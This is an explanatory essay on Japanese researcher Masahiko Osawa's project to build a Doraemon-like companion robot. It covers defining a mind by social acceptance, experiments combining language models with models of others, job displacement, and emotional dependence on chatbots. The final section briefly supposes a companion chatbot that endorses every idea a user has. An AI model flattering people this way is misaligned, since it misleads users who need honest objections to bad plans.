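# Masahiko Osawa on living with AI and the social risks of AGI in Japan

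## Who is Masahiko Osawa, and what are they trying to build?

Masahiko Osawa (大澤正彦) is a Japanese computer scientist and associate professor at Nihon University in Tokyo who studies how people and machines interact. Their declared goal is to build a real Doraemon, the robot cat from a long-running Japanese manga, and they have given themselves thirty years to do it, from 2014 to 2044.

*Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023) describes Doraemon as a character from a series that began in 1969, who helps a young boy, Nobita, with schoolwork, bullying and other childhood troubles and becomes his close friend. In the paper, one group at a workshop on designing care robots took Doraemon as its model. The paper's narrator, who had grown up with fictional androids that were mostly servile or threatening, had to look the character up. In tourism.jp's *We Ask AI Researcher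 Mr. Masahiko Osawa What Travel Will Look Like*, an interview from January 2025, Osawa fondly recalls that Nobita comes crying, Doraemon pulls out a gadget, things end rather badly, and the story carries on anyway.

Osawa graduated from Keio University in 2015 and completed a doctorate there in 2020, according to the profile in Keio University's *Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan’s World-Leading HAI Technology*. They joined Nihon University as an assistant professor that April, became director of its Research Institute for the Next-Generation Society (RINGS) in December, and became an associate professor in 2023. Their 2020 book, *Doraemon wo Honki de Tsukuru* ("Building Doraemon for Real"), follows the project from the original wish to the laboratory's small prototype robots.

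Osawa's doctoral thesis, "Research on mutual adaptation of humans and agents toward the realization of AGI", is 294 pages long, according to *Osawa Laboratory, Nihon University, College of Humanities and Sciences*, a 2024 notice of joint research from the chemical company artience. In *心を感じるロボットをみんなでつくる* (2023), a long interview in the Japanese magazine アド・スタディーズ, Osawa says the thesis made them the only researcher in Japan with a doctorate on AGI. The degree itself is in engineering, so the claim depends on which theses count as being about AGI.

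### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can, not only the tasks it was built for. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher Osawa worked with as a student, stressed in Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017) that an AGI would solve problems its designers did not have in mind.

Human-agent interaction (HAI) is the study of how people and artificial agents behave together, treating the two as one system. Most AI researchers use "agent" to mean a system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides for itself and acts. 山田's *HAIヒューマンエージェントインタラクション* (2021), an overview by Seiji Yamada, one of the founders of the field, instead defines an agent as an artefact that people feel to be somehow human. Yamada admits that this definition depends on the observer's subjective impression, which engineers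 find awkward. Osawa uses the word in the same way. 大澤's *令和６年度 日本大学文理学部付置研究所 所員個人研究費 研究実績報告書* (2025), Osawa's report to the university on a year's research, lists robots, computer-generated characters and chatbots as typical agents.

Yamada gives an example of the field's work. People guess a robot's abilities from its looks and lose interest if it then disappoints them. Yamada's group tested this with two robots that look very different, Sony's robot dog AIBO and a Lego Mindstorms machine, and found that the gap between expected and actual ability had a statistically significant effect on whether people kept interacting. Yamada concludes that designers should make an agent look less capable than it is.

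Hirotaka Osawa (大澤博隆), at Keio University, is a different researcher in the same field. His *Human-Agent Interaction and Imagination Expanding Society* (2025) also distinguishes agents from mere tools.

In the debate about the dangers of advanced AI, alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. HAI has a related idea called "behaviour alignment", the subject of Yosuke Fukuchi's doctoral thesis, *AIエージェントの挙動に関する共通認識の構築に向けた人とのコミュニケーションモデルの研究*. Under behaviour alignment, the agent should recognise what behaviour people expect of it, and people should also be able to understand what the agent is going to do, whereas alignment in the usual sense leaves all the adjustment to the machine.

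### The whole brain architecture approach

Osawa first approached AGI through brain-like AI. In the summer of 2013, Yamakawa began discussing with two colleagues, Yuji Ichisugi and Yutaka Matsuo, whether progress in deep learning and neuroscience had made such AI feasible. They started a study group by the end of that year, as Yamakawa recounts in Dentsu-ho's *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか* (2015). Osawa took part, and in the summer of 2014, as a fourth-year undergraduate, he and the study group's younger members founded a separate organisation, the Whole Brain Architecture Future Leaders. It drew people from AI, neuroscience, psychology and design. Osawa put its membership at about 2,500 in 2023, and the 2025 profile by tourism.jp gives 2,600.

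The approach is meant to narrow the search for a workable design. A general intelligence would have to combine many learning mechanisms, and there are far too many possible combinations to try. The brain is one combination that works, so it makes sense to look among designs that resemble it. The premise, which Yamakawa (2021) states as a hypothesis in *The whole brain architecture approach*, is that engineers can reproduce the brain's functions by combining machine-learning modules, each with a well-defined job.

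The work is then split between two groups. One draws up a reference architecture, which combines a map of the brain's circuits and connections with a diagram that assigns a computing function to each part. The other writes software from the diagram and needs little knowledge of neuroscience. Yamakawa sets the level of detail between whole brain regions, which are too coarse to explain behaviour, and the chemistry inside single neurons, which would take too much computing power to simulate. The smallest unit is a population of neurons of the same type in the same place.

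The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are one example. Part of the striatum corresponds to a module that calculates the value of each possible action. The substantia nigra, which releases dopamine, corresponds to a module that calculates the difference between the actual and predicted reward. This circuit closely matches a known learning algorithm. But Yamakawa concedes that neuroscientists understand the operating principles of only a few regions, so for most of the brain the diagram is informed guesswork that developers have to keep checking against the anatomy.

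Osawa helped make the case for this approach in *Whole Brain Architecture Approach Is a Feasible Way* (Yamakawa, Osawa and Matsuo, 2016). The three wrote that deep learning had brought AI to roughly the level of an infant, but that it still lacked the ability to solve problems flexibly by recombining knowledge. They looked for that ability in the brain's wiring. People around the study group were also aware that success might be dangerous. Ichisugi (一杉) noted in a 2014 conference paper, *全脳アーキテクチャの解明を足がかりとした汎用人工知能の実現可能性*, that AGI carries potential risks and needs suitable regulation.

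### Interaction instead of programs

In 2014 Osawa belonged to a laboratory trying to produce intelligence through programming and deep learning. Osawa told アド・スタディーズ that they looked down on the HAI laboratory, whose members seemed to be playing with toy-like robots that had nothing to do with intelligence. Around the start of the master's course, they heard Michita Imai, a Keio professor and another of HAI's founders, speak about interaction and intelligence at a campus event on AI. Osawa began to suspect that interaction was the essence of what they had been trying to program. The date of the event is slightly uncertain because the English version of the Keio interview also places it in the first year of the master's, while the Japanese original, 塾's *日本が世界に誇る「HAI」のテクノロジーで人に寄り添う「ドラえもんを本気でつくる」* (2026), places it in Osawa's undergraduate years. Osawa studied under Imai from the second year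 of the master's until the doctorate.

Osawa defends the new view by arguing that intelligence exists only together with an environment. A naked human in outer space or the deep sea would die and so stop being an intelligent system. A Japanese speaker who goes abroad without knowing English still counts as intelligent but struggles to communicate. A program, however, stays the same at the bottom of the sea, so anyone who equates intelligence with the program would have to say that the same intelligence is present there. Osawa thinks that definition misses the kind of intelligence they want to build.

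This argument is weak as a proof. The first example conflates being alive with being intelligent, and most people would say that the traveller still has their abilities but finds them hard to use. The argument works better as a reason for choosing what to study. If the goal is a robot that a particular child can live with, the robot's program is only part of what has to work, so the researcher should study Nobita and Doraemon together. Osawa also gave a practical reason in the Keio University interview, saying that the robot is technically easier to build when people help it.

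Osawa's experience at Keio had prepared them for Imai's talk. They had come from a technical high school, and on a karaoke outing found that everyone else was excited about songs Osawa had never heard of. Osawa realized that people might not accept a Doraemon made by someone whose values were so different from theirs. For three years Osawa avoided science and technology outside required classes and spent the time on student clubs, volunteering and part-time jobs. They said in 2025 that they had once wanted to be the smartest and beat everyone to a Doraemon, but after those years wanted to build it with other people. Whether others would accept the result had become part of the engineering problem, and Osawa later defined Doraemon by that acceptance.

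The publication record fits this account. The bibliography *Masahiko Osawa* lists 19 papers from 2016 to 2024. The early ones include models of working memory, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Four of the five papers from 2018 were at the International Conference on Human-Agent Interaction. In the 2026 interview, Osawa still names the hippocampus as a research subject.

### From avoiding language to using it

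The other change of mind came later and was about language. In *Anthropomorphic Character as a Milestone of Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Osawa, Kawasaki and colleagues (2017) proposed that AGI researchers should first aim to build Minidora, a character from the Doraemon anime who cannot speak natural language and needs human help. They thought this was both technically possible and socially valuable. The proposal also fits Yamada's rule about modest appearances, since people don't expect a Minidora to hold a conversation.

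Osawa at first deliberately kept language out of Doraemon. They told 塾 that if Doraemon used words superficially, the essential parts of its intelligence would become harder to see. Fluency might hide how little a machine understood about the person in front of it. Osawa later came to think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had captured something essential about intelligence, and started to use them.

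The group's use of language models still reflects its earlier work. In fiscal year 2024, Osawa's group tried two ways of combining a language model with a model of others, the part of an AI system that infers what another person thinks, wants or intends. One method, LEC, puts the language model inside the model of others, and the other, CEL, does the reverse. The group wanted a machine that could pick up, in dialogue, what a speaker means but does not say. Osawa reports better performance only for LEC, and lists making the experimental results more reliable as one of the next tasks. The result is early, but it won the project a national research grant.

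Osawa has not concluded that language models are enough. In the 2026 interview they say that conventional deep learning still has difficulty producing a *kokoro* (roughly, a heart or mind) that everybody would recognise as Doraemon's, and that HAI has to supply what is missing. In the English version they say, more tentatively than in the Japanese, that Doraemon-like intelligence "could be closely tied" to having a heart, while in the Japanese they say that the essence of the intelligence people want from Doraemon lies in having one. Osawa has now applied the word "essence" to interaction, to *kokoro* and to what language models capture, but does not explain in either interview how the three are related.

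### The plan to 2044

Osawa made the thirty-year plan in 2014 and divides it into quarters. By 2023 the first quarter was over, and they counted among the results so far a doctorate, a research centre, a large circle of collaborators, a definition of Doraemon and a prototype robot. They told アド・スタディーズ that by the midpoint, 2029, they aim to get results from the new Community AI Project and secure conditions in which they can concentrate on Doraemon. These targets are mostly organisational, and Osawa attached no technical test to the date. In 2026 they said that the project had moved faster than expected, but the progress they listed was again largely definitions, identified technologies and support, so outsiders have little to check the claim against.

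RINGS is the plan's institutional base, although Osawa answers both yes and no when asked whether it exists to build Doraemon. Its motto is about a hundred people achieving a hundred people's dreams, and its students come from every discipline in the college. One of them, who has low vision, made a white cane that gives directions by vibration alone, so that the user can listen to music while walking. Until 2022, Osawa's researchers worked in three teams. One built robots that seem to people to have minds, another wrote programs that read people's minds, and the third supported the organisation and helped bring the technology into use. In 2023, with four researchers in place, Osawa wanted to start merging the robots with the mind-reading programs.

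Osawa has a thirty-year plan even though they do not believe in forecasts. They told tourism.jp with a laugh that predicting the future is unnecessary and meaningless, since even specialists cannot keep up with the technology. The plan therefore leaves the means open, and Osawa intends to use whatever new technology appears in the next ten or twenty years if it helps.

Osawa insists that 2044 is the date for completing the project (*kanryō*), not for perfecting Doraemon (*kansei*). A perfected Doraemon would be one that everybody in the world accepted, and Osawa believes that each person has a different image of the character. They say they will still do their utmost to get there. But they also want the experts and members of the public who take part to find happiness in making it. By that standard, the project could finish on time and do some good with a fairly modest robot, so in 2044 it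 may be hard to say whether the plan has failed.

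## What does Osawa mean by an AI that is a friend?

For Osawa, an AI is a friend if people accept it as one. They define Doraemon in the same way, and the mind too.

### Definition by acceptance

Engineers usually define what they are building by a list of functions and consider it finished when it can do everything on the list. Osawa doubts that anyone could write such a list for Doraemon. When Osawa asked on Twitter whether Doraemon's head should be hard or soft, about 60% said hard and 40% said soft. Osawa told アド・スタディーズ that a majority vote would not help because the result would still clash with somebody's image of the character. Osawa therefore defines Doraemon by social recognition, meaning that something is Doraemon if everybody accepts it as Doraemon.

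Osawa uses friendship as an everyday example. People are friends because they think they are, not because they have checked each other against requirements such as messaging once a week and helping each other in trouble. Osawa believes the same is true of the mind, or *kokoro*. The body has no organ called the *kokoro*, and nobody has proved that minds exist, yet people are sure that they and others have one. When Osawa's three-year-old daughter was asked where the *kokoro* was, she pointed to her chest. He therefore decided to count a robot as having a mind if everybody accepts that it has one, without requiring a list of functions.

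Ayu Iida and Osawa (2025), in *社会的承認によって定義された心がある AI*, put this more formally. They concede that papers promising an AI with a mind are mostly dubious. Under a functional definition, an artefact *x* is a *Y* if it has every function in some agreed set. Under social recognition, *x* is a *Y* if every party believes that *x* is a *Y*. Iida and Osawa admit that unanimity is unrealistic, so they suggest ways to relax this condition. Researchers could count only the beliefs people hold after interacting with the artefact for a certain time, or only the beliefs of one community, in which case *x* might be a *Y* for that community and not for others.

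The community version suits a household robot, because Nobita's family could accept a machine as Doraemon even if strangers did not. Strangers would still matter somewhat. In artience's notice of joint research, members of Osawa's laboratory write that a world like Doraemon's needs both a personal agent close to each person and a society that tolerates that agent.

It is less clear that social recognition solves the problem of the head. For everybody to accept a soft-headed Doraemon, the people who imagine a hard head would have to accept it. They might, since people often get used to a version of a character that they would have drawn differently. But Osawa polled people on what the head should be like, not on what they would tolerate.

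### Sensing a mind

If acceptance is the goal, an engineer needs to know what happens when a person accepts that something has a mind. Osawa takes the answer from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three "stances" that people use to predict and interpret behaviour. Osawa illustrates all three with a smartphone.

Someone who lets go of a phone expects it to fall because they treat it as an object that obeys the laws of physics. This is the physical stance. In principle they could explain swiping the screen the same way, through capacitance and the flow of electrons in a semiconductor, but instead they rely on a learned rule that a swipe brings up the next screen. This is the design stance. When a friend calls, they wonder what the friend wants and start talking, without thinking about how the phone turns a voice into a signal or looking up a rule for answering "good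 morning". They predict and interpret what the friend does by considering the friend's intentions, which is the intentional stance. Osawa says that sensing a mind consists of taking this stance.

Osawa equates the two because nobody can see into another person's mind. People instead assume that others work roughly as they do, and act on that assumption. Osawa remarks that society would be impossible if people refused to deal with anyone until they knew everything in that person's mind. The assumption also makes it easier to meet strangers. A new employee who introduces themselves causes less unease than a new AI technology, although both are first encounters. If sensing a mind in another person is nothing more than taking the intentional stance, then people who take that stance towards a robot are sensing a mind in it.

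Osawa wants to use this to make technology easier to approach. Grandparents baffled by a smartphone become willing to learn when a grandchild offers to practise with them. Osawa would like the machine itself to take the grandchild's role.

But the phone example doesn't show that people would treat a robot as a device and a friend at once, as Osawa's idea requires. During the call, the user attributes intentions to the friend, while the phone remains a device with rules. People can also take the intentional stance without believing in a mind. Dennett's standard example of the stance was a chess computer. A player does best by assuming that the computer wants to win and will protect its queen, and most players can do this without feeling that they are facing a mind. Iida and Osawa are more careful on this point than the interview, saying only that believing in a mind and taking the intentional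 stance seem to have something in common. They also note that people sometimes take the design stance towards each other, for instance towards a colleague who is mechanically following the boss's instructions.

### Three steps to a robot with a mind

Osawa's research programme has three steps. First, his laboratory builds a robot in which people sense a mind, and works out how they come to sense it. Next, it programs that process into the robot so that the robot can attribute a mind to a person. Finally, the robot applies the same program to its own behaviour and attributes a mind to itself.

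Osawa's example of the first step is a trash-can robot by Michio Okada, a professor at Toyohashi University of Technology. In *“弱いロボット”だからできること*, Okada (2022) explains that the robot is meant to collect litter but has no arms, because an arm would have required machinery fit for gathering minerals on Mars. His group instead put the robot in a square where children were playing. As it tottered near them, the children wondered whether it was looking for rubbish, and some picked up litter and put it in. The robot then made a small bow. Okada calls such machines "weak robots", and got the idea from watching children look after earlier robots that were simply clumsy.

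Osawa takes it as obvious that people sense a mind in the fidgeting trash can. Okada similarly says that people take the intentional stance toward another weak robot, which hesitantly offers tissues to passers-by, because its movements are unsteady. One elderly woman stopped and timed her hand to meet the robot's. Both examples are observations from the street and the playground, and Okada allows that the children with the trash can may only have been playing with a novelty, in which case their help is little evidence that they thought it had a mind. Weakness also has limited uses. Okada once proposed a self-driving system that would admit when it was unsure, and an engineer at a car company rejected the idea at once because customers pay for reliability.

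The second step requires a model of others, and the third turns it into a model of the self. Iida and Osawa explain that the third step would be unnecessary if only people's beliefs counted, because an AI that behaved as if it had a mind would then be enough, however it worked inside. But the AI must believe too, so its makers need a legitimate way for it to form the belief. They propose reusing the model of others. People do something similar when they reason that others probably feel as they would, or copy what worked for somebody else.

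Iida and Osawa also compare this with how people treat pets. A dog's brain is very different from a human one, so its mental states should be too, but owners get along with dogs by assuming that they are happy or angry in roughly the human way. The comparison supports the idea that a shared model makes interaction easier, but not that the model is accurate, and one would want an accurate model before trusting a robot's conclusion about itself.

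Osawa points out that nobody writes a program called "mind" at any stage of the scheme. Osawa also calls the whole scheme provisional and hopes to replace it with a better one.

### The small robot and the first tests

The laboratory's own small robot follows the 2017 proposal to start with Minidora. In *「しりとり」に含まれる手がかりが「準」自然言語の意味推測に与える影響*, Masaya Katsu, Ayano Nakajima and colleagues (2023) had people play *shiritori* with an agent whose words consist only of the sounds "do" and "ra". In *shiritori*, each word must start with the last sound of the previous one. Because players know how the agent's word should begin, they have a clue to its meaning. One experiment varied when people received information that could help them guess. The design resembles Okada's trash can in that the person supplies what the machine lacks.

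Another project deals with robots switching off. According to Osawa's report for fiscal 2024, a motionless robot can make a bad impression on people. The group proposed that the agent's "soul" should visibly leave the body before the body stops. Anyone who defines a mind by what people accept as one would naturally worry about this, because people may stop accepting that a companion has a mind if it suddenly looks like a dead object.

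Iida and Osawa ran the most direct test of the three-step programme, a small study of whether people are more inclined to see a mind in an AI that seems to think the way they do. They wrote short exchanges in three situations. In one, a person says they will drink tonight and the AI advises against it. The person's reason is either a habit (they always have beer with dinner) or a desire and a belief (they feel like a beer, and bought some yesterday). The AI's reason is either a rule (there is a health check tomorrow) or a desire and a belief (it wants the person to stay healthy, and they have been drinking too much). Thirteen people aged 21 to 24 read all twelve combinations and rated the AI from 1 (a mere machine with no mind) to 7 (close to a human with a mind).

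In all three situations, the AI scored higher when it gave a desire and a belief as its reasons. Contrary to the hypothesis, matching the AI's kind of reason to the person's made no clear difference, and in one situation the matching pair scored noticeably lower. The first result is also uncertain, because the replies with desires and beliefs were longer and some participants found their logic mechanical. Iida and Osawa say the experiment needs a major overhaul, perhaps with video, real robots or much longer interaction.

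They also suspect that the question was too vague, because each person has their own idea of what a mind is. They rightly call this a potentially serious problem for development based on social recognition. If a mind is whatever people accept as one, asking people whether they accept it should be the best possible measurement. Doubting their answers implies that having a mind depends on more than being accepted as having one.

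### Reading what people leave unsaid

The laboratory has gone furthest with the second step, where the machine models a person. Its methods, LEC and CEL, both use a simple theory of how people reply in conversation. The listener works out the speaker's intention from what the speaker said, believes and wants, then forms an intention of their own and chooses words to carry it out.

In LEC ("LLM Embedded in Cognitive Model"), an ordinary computer program links these three stages, and a language model carries out each one separately. In CEL ("Cognitive Model Embedded in LLM"), a single prompt describes all three stages, and one language model works through them without such a program.

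Iida and Osawa (2026) describe the main test in *大規模言語モデルの性能に伴って向上しない意図推定能力は認知モデルと統合することで向上する*. It uses the indirect manners Kyoto is known for. A guest has been at the host's house for two hours. The host wants the guest to go home and says, "That's a very nice watch you're wearing." The AI plays the guest, who doesn't want the host to think badly of them. A reply succeeds if it contains words that fit the hidden meaning, so thanking the host for the compliment is not enough.

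Iida and Osawa compared LEC and CEL with a plain language model that had the same facts about both people's beliefs and desires but no theory of how to derive a reply from them. They used three OpenAI models (gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.2) and ten combinations of settings, and generated ten replies for each case, 900 in all. The plain model's best success rate was 60% on both gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-5.2. On gpt-4.1 it did worse than on the older gpt-3.5-turbo at every setting. LEC did at least as well as the plain model throughout. CEL failed on gpt-3.5-turbo, probably because the prompt was too long for it, but beat the plain model on the two newer models. This helps to explain why the fiscal 2024 report listed an improvement only for LEC. The 2026 paper plots the success rates of LEC and CEL but doesn't give the figures, so the size of the gain can only be estimated.

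The result is good evidence that the added structure helps with this task. The evidence is weak for the broader suggestion that language models don't get better at reading intentions as they improve in general, because it comes from three models and one scenario, and the first author judged most of the replies by hand. Other studies suggest that they do get better. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, found that larger models interpret implied meaning more like people do. 伊勢野, 大橋 and colleagues, in *Theory of mindのベンチマーク指標は対話能力と関係があるのか*, tested seven language models and found that those with higher scores for reasoning about other minds also tended to do better in dialogue.

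Language may also matter. Sumi, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *LLM multilingual comparison in intent understanding tasks*, found that LLMs' performance varied with the language of the prompt, especially in situations peculiar to Japanese. Iida and Osawa report that later tests in six languages produced the same overall pattern as in Japanese.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers tell the AI what the host believes and wants, including that the host would like the guest to leave. The task therefore tests whether a system can use what it is told about another person's mind. A real guest has to work out the host's wishes from the remark about the watch, the time and the host's face. Iida and Osawa identify this as a problem for future work.

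### Can everybody be wrong?

If the programme succeeds and everybody accepts that the robot has a mind, Dennett's view gives Osawa some support but sets a stricter test than acceptance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that all it takes for a system to have beliefs and desires is that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what physics already predicts. People might accept a charming robot as having a mind after one afternoon, then find that treating it as a thinking being makes them predict its behaviour wrongly. On Dennett's view, they would have been mistaken. The version of social recognition that waits until people have interacted with the robot for some time comes closer to his test, because it gives them time to discover that their predictions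 are wrong.

The American philosopher John Searle rejected both tests. Kawahara, Omichi and Takahashi, in *AIは人間らしく話ができるか*, cite his "Chinese room" as the famous reply to the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can behave so intelligently that people cannot tell it from a human. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room, using a rulebook to answer Chinese messages. The replies are so good that Chinese speakers outside believe they are writing to someone who understands Chinese. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand language either.

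A common answer is that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even if the person doesn't. This should appeal to an HAI researcher, who already treats the person and the machine as one system. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still not understand a word. Philosophers still disagree about whether that reply works. But the thought experiment at least shows that "everyone accepts that it understands" and "it understands" mean different things, even if one is never true without the other.

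In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argued that certain pieces of paper are money because people collectively accept them as money. Friendship is somewhat like this, and perhaps so is being Doraemon, a fictional character whose identity the public largely decides. Searle thought minds were different, because a person in pain is in pain whether or not anyone acknowledges it. Even with money, people can be wrong about a particular case, since a forged banknote is still forged if every shopkeeper accepts it.

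Osawa's words allow a modest reading and a bold one. In アド・スタディーズ, Osawa says that the laboratory chose to aim for a robot whose *kokoro* connects with people's, rather than a robot that has one, and that acceptance is the essence of mind "that we are seeking". On the modest reading, social recognition is a design target that lets the engineers know when to stop, and Osawa makes no claim about whether the robot feels anything. This is a sensible way to run a project when nobody agrees on the functions of a mind.

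But Osawa also says that people decide by social recognition that they themselves have minds, and asks whether being accepted as having a mind isn't the same as having one. Taken literally, this means that unanimous acceptance could never be mistaken, because the acceptance itself would make it true. A robot would gain a mind once everyone accepted that it had one, and lose it if someone began to doubt it. The definition would also be circular. To believe that a robot has a mind, people must already have some idea of what a mind is, and that idea can't just be "whatever people believe has a mind". The modest reading avoids these problems and is enough for Osawa's engineering.

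If people are to rely on the robot, its internal workings also matter. In the lecture *生成AI時代のインタラクションサイエンス*, Natsuki Oka (2026) argues that fluency alone does not make an interaction trustworthy. Language models now rival people on several tests of reasoning about other minds, but Oka cautions that an ability seen from outside need not come from a single mechanism. People could therefore accept a robot that handles ordinary conversation well but fails in situations they didn't expect, and its friendly manner would not show that its aims were safe.

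Friendship is the most promising case for Osawa, but it requires more than one person's acceptance. Someone who learns that a friend only wanted their money will usually conclude that the friendship was never real, however sincerely they had believed in it. A lonely owner could likewise come to depend on a robot that has no regard for them. Iida and Osawa seem to see this, because they add "mutually" in brackets when they describe friends as people who think they are friends. By that definition, the robot has to regard Nobita as a friend too. This requirement is a better reason for the second and third steps than the wish to make acceptance unanimous. LEC is the closest the laboratory has come to meeting it so far, and someone still has to tell LEC what the other person wants.

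## Which risks to society has Osawa raised, and which does a companion AI create?

Osawa's public remarks about AI and society are mostly about people being left behind. Osawa wants technology to benefit people who don't understand it, and wants everyone to have enough free time to get used to it. Osawa has said much less about what could go wrong with a machine that people love, though studies of chatbots now provide some evidence on that.

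### What is on record

Osawa told アド・スタディーズ in 2023 that the research is meant to bring about an era in which science and technology benefit everyone, not only specialists. This was an aim rather than a warning, but it implies a complaint about the present, when many people find technology unpleasant to deal with. Osawa wants the technology itself to overcome that.

In the same interview, speaking about universities rather than AI, Osawa criticised a society that values people by their grades and their *hensachi*, the score that shows how far a Japanese student is above or below the exam average. Osawa became a lecturer partly to change this attitude, and gave every student individual attention in the laboratory's first year. Osawa tried to do the same for a larger group in the second year and ended up in hospital twice in one month. Osawa then introduced formal procedures, but realised that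 these would turn any student who didn't fit them into a failure. The students now set their own goals and review them in a quarterly presentation, and Osawa tries to look after anyone the procedures miss.

This experience explains some of the appeal of a Doraemon, since a personal agent for each person might give everybody the individual attention that one teacher cannot. Osawa doesn't make that connection in the interview.

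By January 2025, Osawa was discussing the speed of change. Osawa had been asked whether they foresaw ChatGPT, and told tourism.jp that they had "predicted the unpredictable", so it was both expected and unexpected. Osawa thought it more useful to ask whether people can accept something they didn't expect, and gave the example of travelling by remote-controlled robot. People might not be surprised that this is possible, but still might not be ready to accept it.

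That question leaves out whether people should accept the technology. Someone who refuses a remote-controlled robot may be unused to it, or may object to it sending video of their family to a company. More free time would help people get used to the robot, but the privacy problem calls for a different robot or a law.

These two interviews, the 2024 announcement with artience and the 2026 interview with Keio University contain no statement by Osawa on job losses, the singularity (a point at which AI progress would become too fast for people to follow or control), misuse, regulation, loss of control or emotional dependence. The interviewers asked about the Doraemon dream, the laboratory, student life and the future of travel rather than these subjects, so the lack of statements is weak evidence of Osawa's views. The magazine アド・スタディーズ recommends Osawa's 2020 book to readers thinking about a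 happy society with AI, but the recommendation doesn't show which dangers the book discusses.

### Who gets the free hour?

Osawa advises people to live with rapid change by having more free time. They said this with a laugh, but added that people who accept new technologies will survive in the next generation. According to the English version of the interview, people who are constantly working are "able to accept new technologies". This contradicts the rest of the answer, so the translator probably left out a "not".

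Osawa suggests taking a trip on the last weekend of every month and planning the trips a year ahead. Travellers can think back over the past month, collect new things that have come out, and try them at work when they return. Osawa says technology now lets people do in seven hours what used to take eight, so they can spend the extra hour on travel.

But the worker doesn't necessarily get that hour. Suppose a company has eight employees who each work eight hours a day, and AI cuts each person's work to seven hours. The company now needs 56 hours of work a day instead of 64. It could send everyone home an hour early, or it could keep the eight-hour day and employ only seven people. In the second case, seven employees have no more free time than before and the eighth loses their job. Osawa's advice works only in the first case, and individual workers rarely get to choose.

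The monthly trips also require money and a predictable schedule. A salaried employee with paid leave could manage them more easily than a nurse on rotating shifts or a single parent with two jobs. The people with the least money and control over their schedules are probably also the ones Osawa most wants technology to reach.

AI may also be reducing job opportunities for young workers, though the evidence is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found little sign in 2026 that AI had caused Canada's decline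 in youth hiring, which also affected jobs with little exposure to AI.

These results don't establish how much AI is to blame, and none of them is about Japan, where large companies recruit graduates in annual batches and the working-age population is shrinking. But if AI is reducing entry-level hiring, young people's problem is probably not a lack of openness to new tools. A 23-year-old may use AI every day and still not get a first job because employers have given beginners' tasks to the same AI. Osawa's plan requires free time, which unemployed graduates have plenty of, but it also requires a workplace where they can try out what they learn.

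Adaptation by individuals also can't fix a shortage of demand. In the slides *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, the economist Tomohiro Inoue of Komazawa University outlines how such a shortage could happen. AI would let companies produce far more, but people who had lost their jobs would have less to spend, so demand could fall behind supply and cause a deep deflationary slump. Retraining might help one worker get a job ahead of another without increasing their combined spending power. Inoue therefore argues for a basic income. The forecast slump depends on AI replacing workers faster than new kinds of work appear. Inoue defines AGI as AI that can do almost everything an average worker does on a computer, and in a 2016 book he expected it in about 2030.

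Osawa's research has a better model of adaptation than the advice about travel and free time. Its aim, according to the report for fiscal 2024, is to find methods that make people and agents adapt to each other more reliably, whereas the advice leaves all the adapting to people. If Osawa applied the research principle to society, employers and developers would have to adjust too, for instance by giving workers paid time to learn a new system or by delaying its introduction until they had learned it.

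### Can people become too attached?

A companion that adapts successfully to its owner brings a different risk, that the owner may come to need it too much. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this risk with 981 adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the participant liked). They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

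By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Since every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change. The clearest pattern was that participants who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more emotionally. But participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have used it more.

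The random assignments give stronger evidence, and the results were mixed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. So a machine that seems more human doesn't necessarily do more harm.

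OpenAI and MIT reported that people who saw the AI as a friend that could fit into their personal life were more likely to have bad outcomes, yet this is how Osawa wants people to see a robot. The finding is again a correlation, and participants used the chatbot for only a little over five minutes a day on average, so it can't show what years with a household robot would do. The participants were also adults, whereas Nobita is a schoolboy. But the finding suggests that accepting an AI as a friend, which Osawa treats as the mark of success, may also help to identify the people most at risk.

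Evidence also suggests that companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. Much of the benefit seemed to come from feeling heard. Dependence could still be a problem, because a companion that reliably makes people feel better for an evening could leave them with fewer friends after a year. The experiments followed people for a week at most, so they don't show whether that happens.

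The risk may depend largely on how a companion AI uses people's trust. Osawa told tourism.jp that their own strength is "followership", or saying "Isn't that great, let's do it!" when somebody else has an idea, and joked that this makes them a kind of Doraemon. A chatbot that did this for every idea would be sycophantic, and somebody with a bad plan might prefer it to a friend who objected. But Osawa also told アド・スタディーズ that they give students a great many comments, mostly telling them they can do better, and press them to rehearse before presentations. In Iida and Osawa's experiment on sensing a mind, the AI likewise advised people not to drink that evening. Osawa's idea of a companion therefore seems to allow disagreement, but the laboratory has not tested whether people would keep accepting a companion that often disagreed with them.

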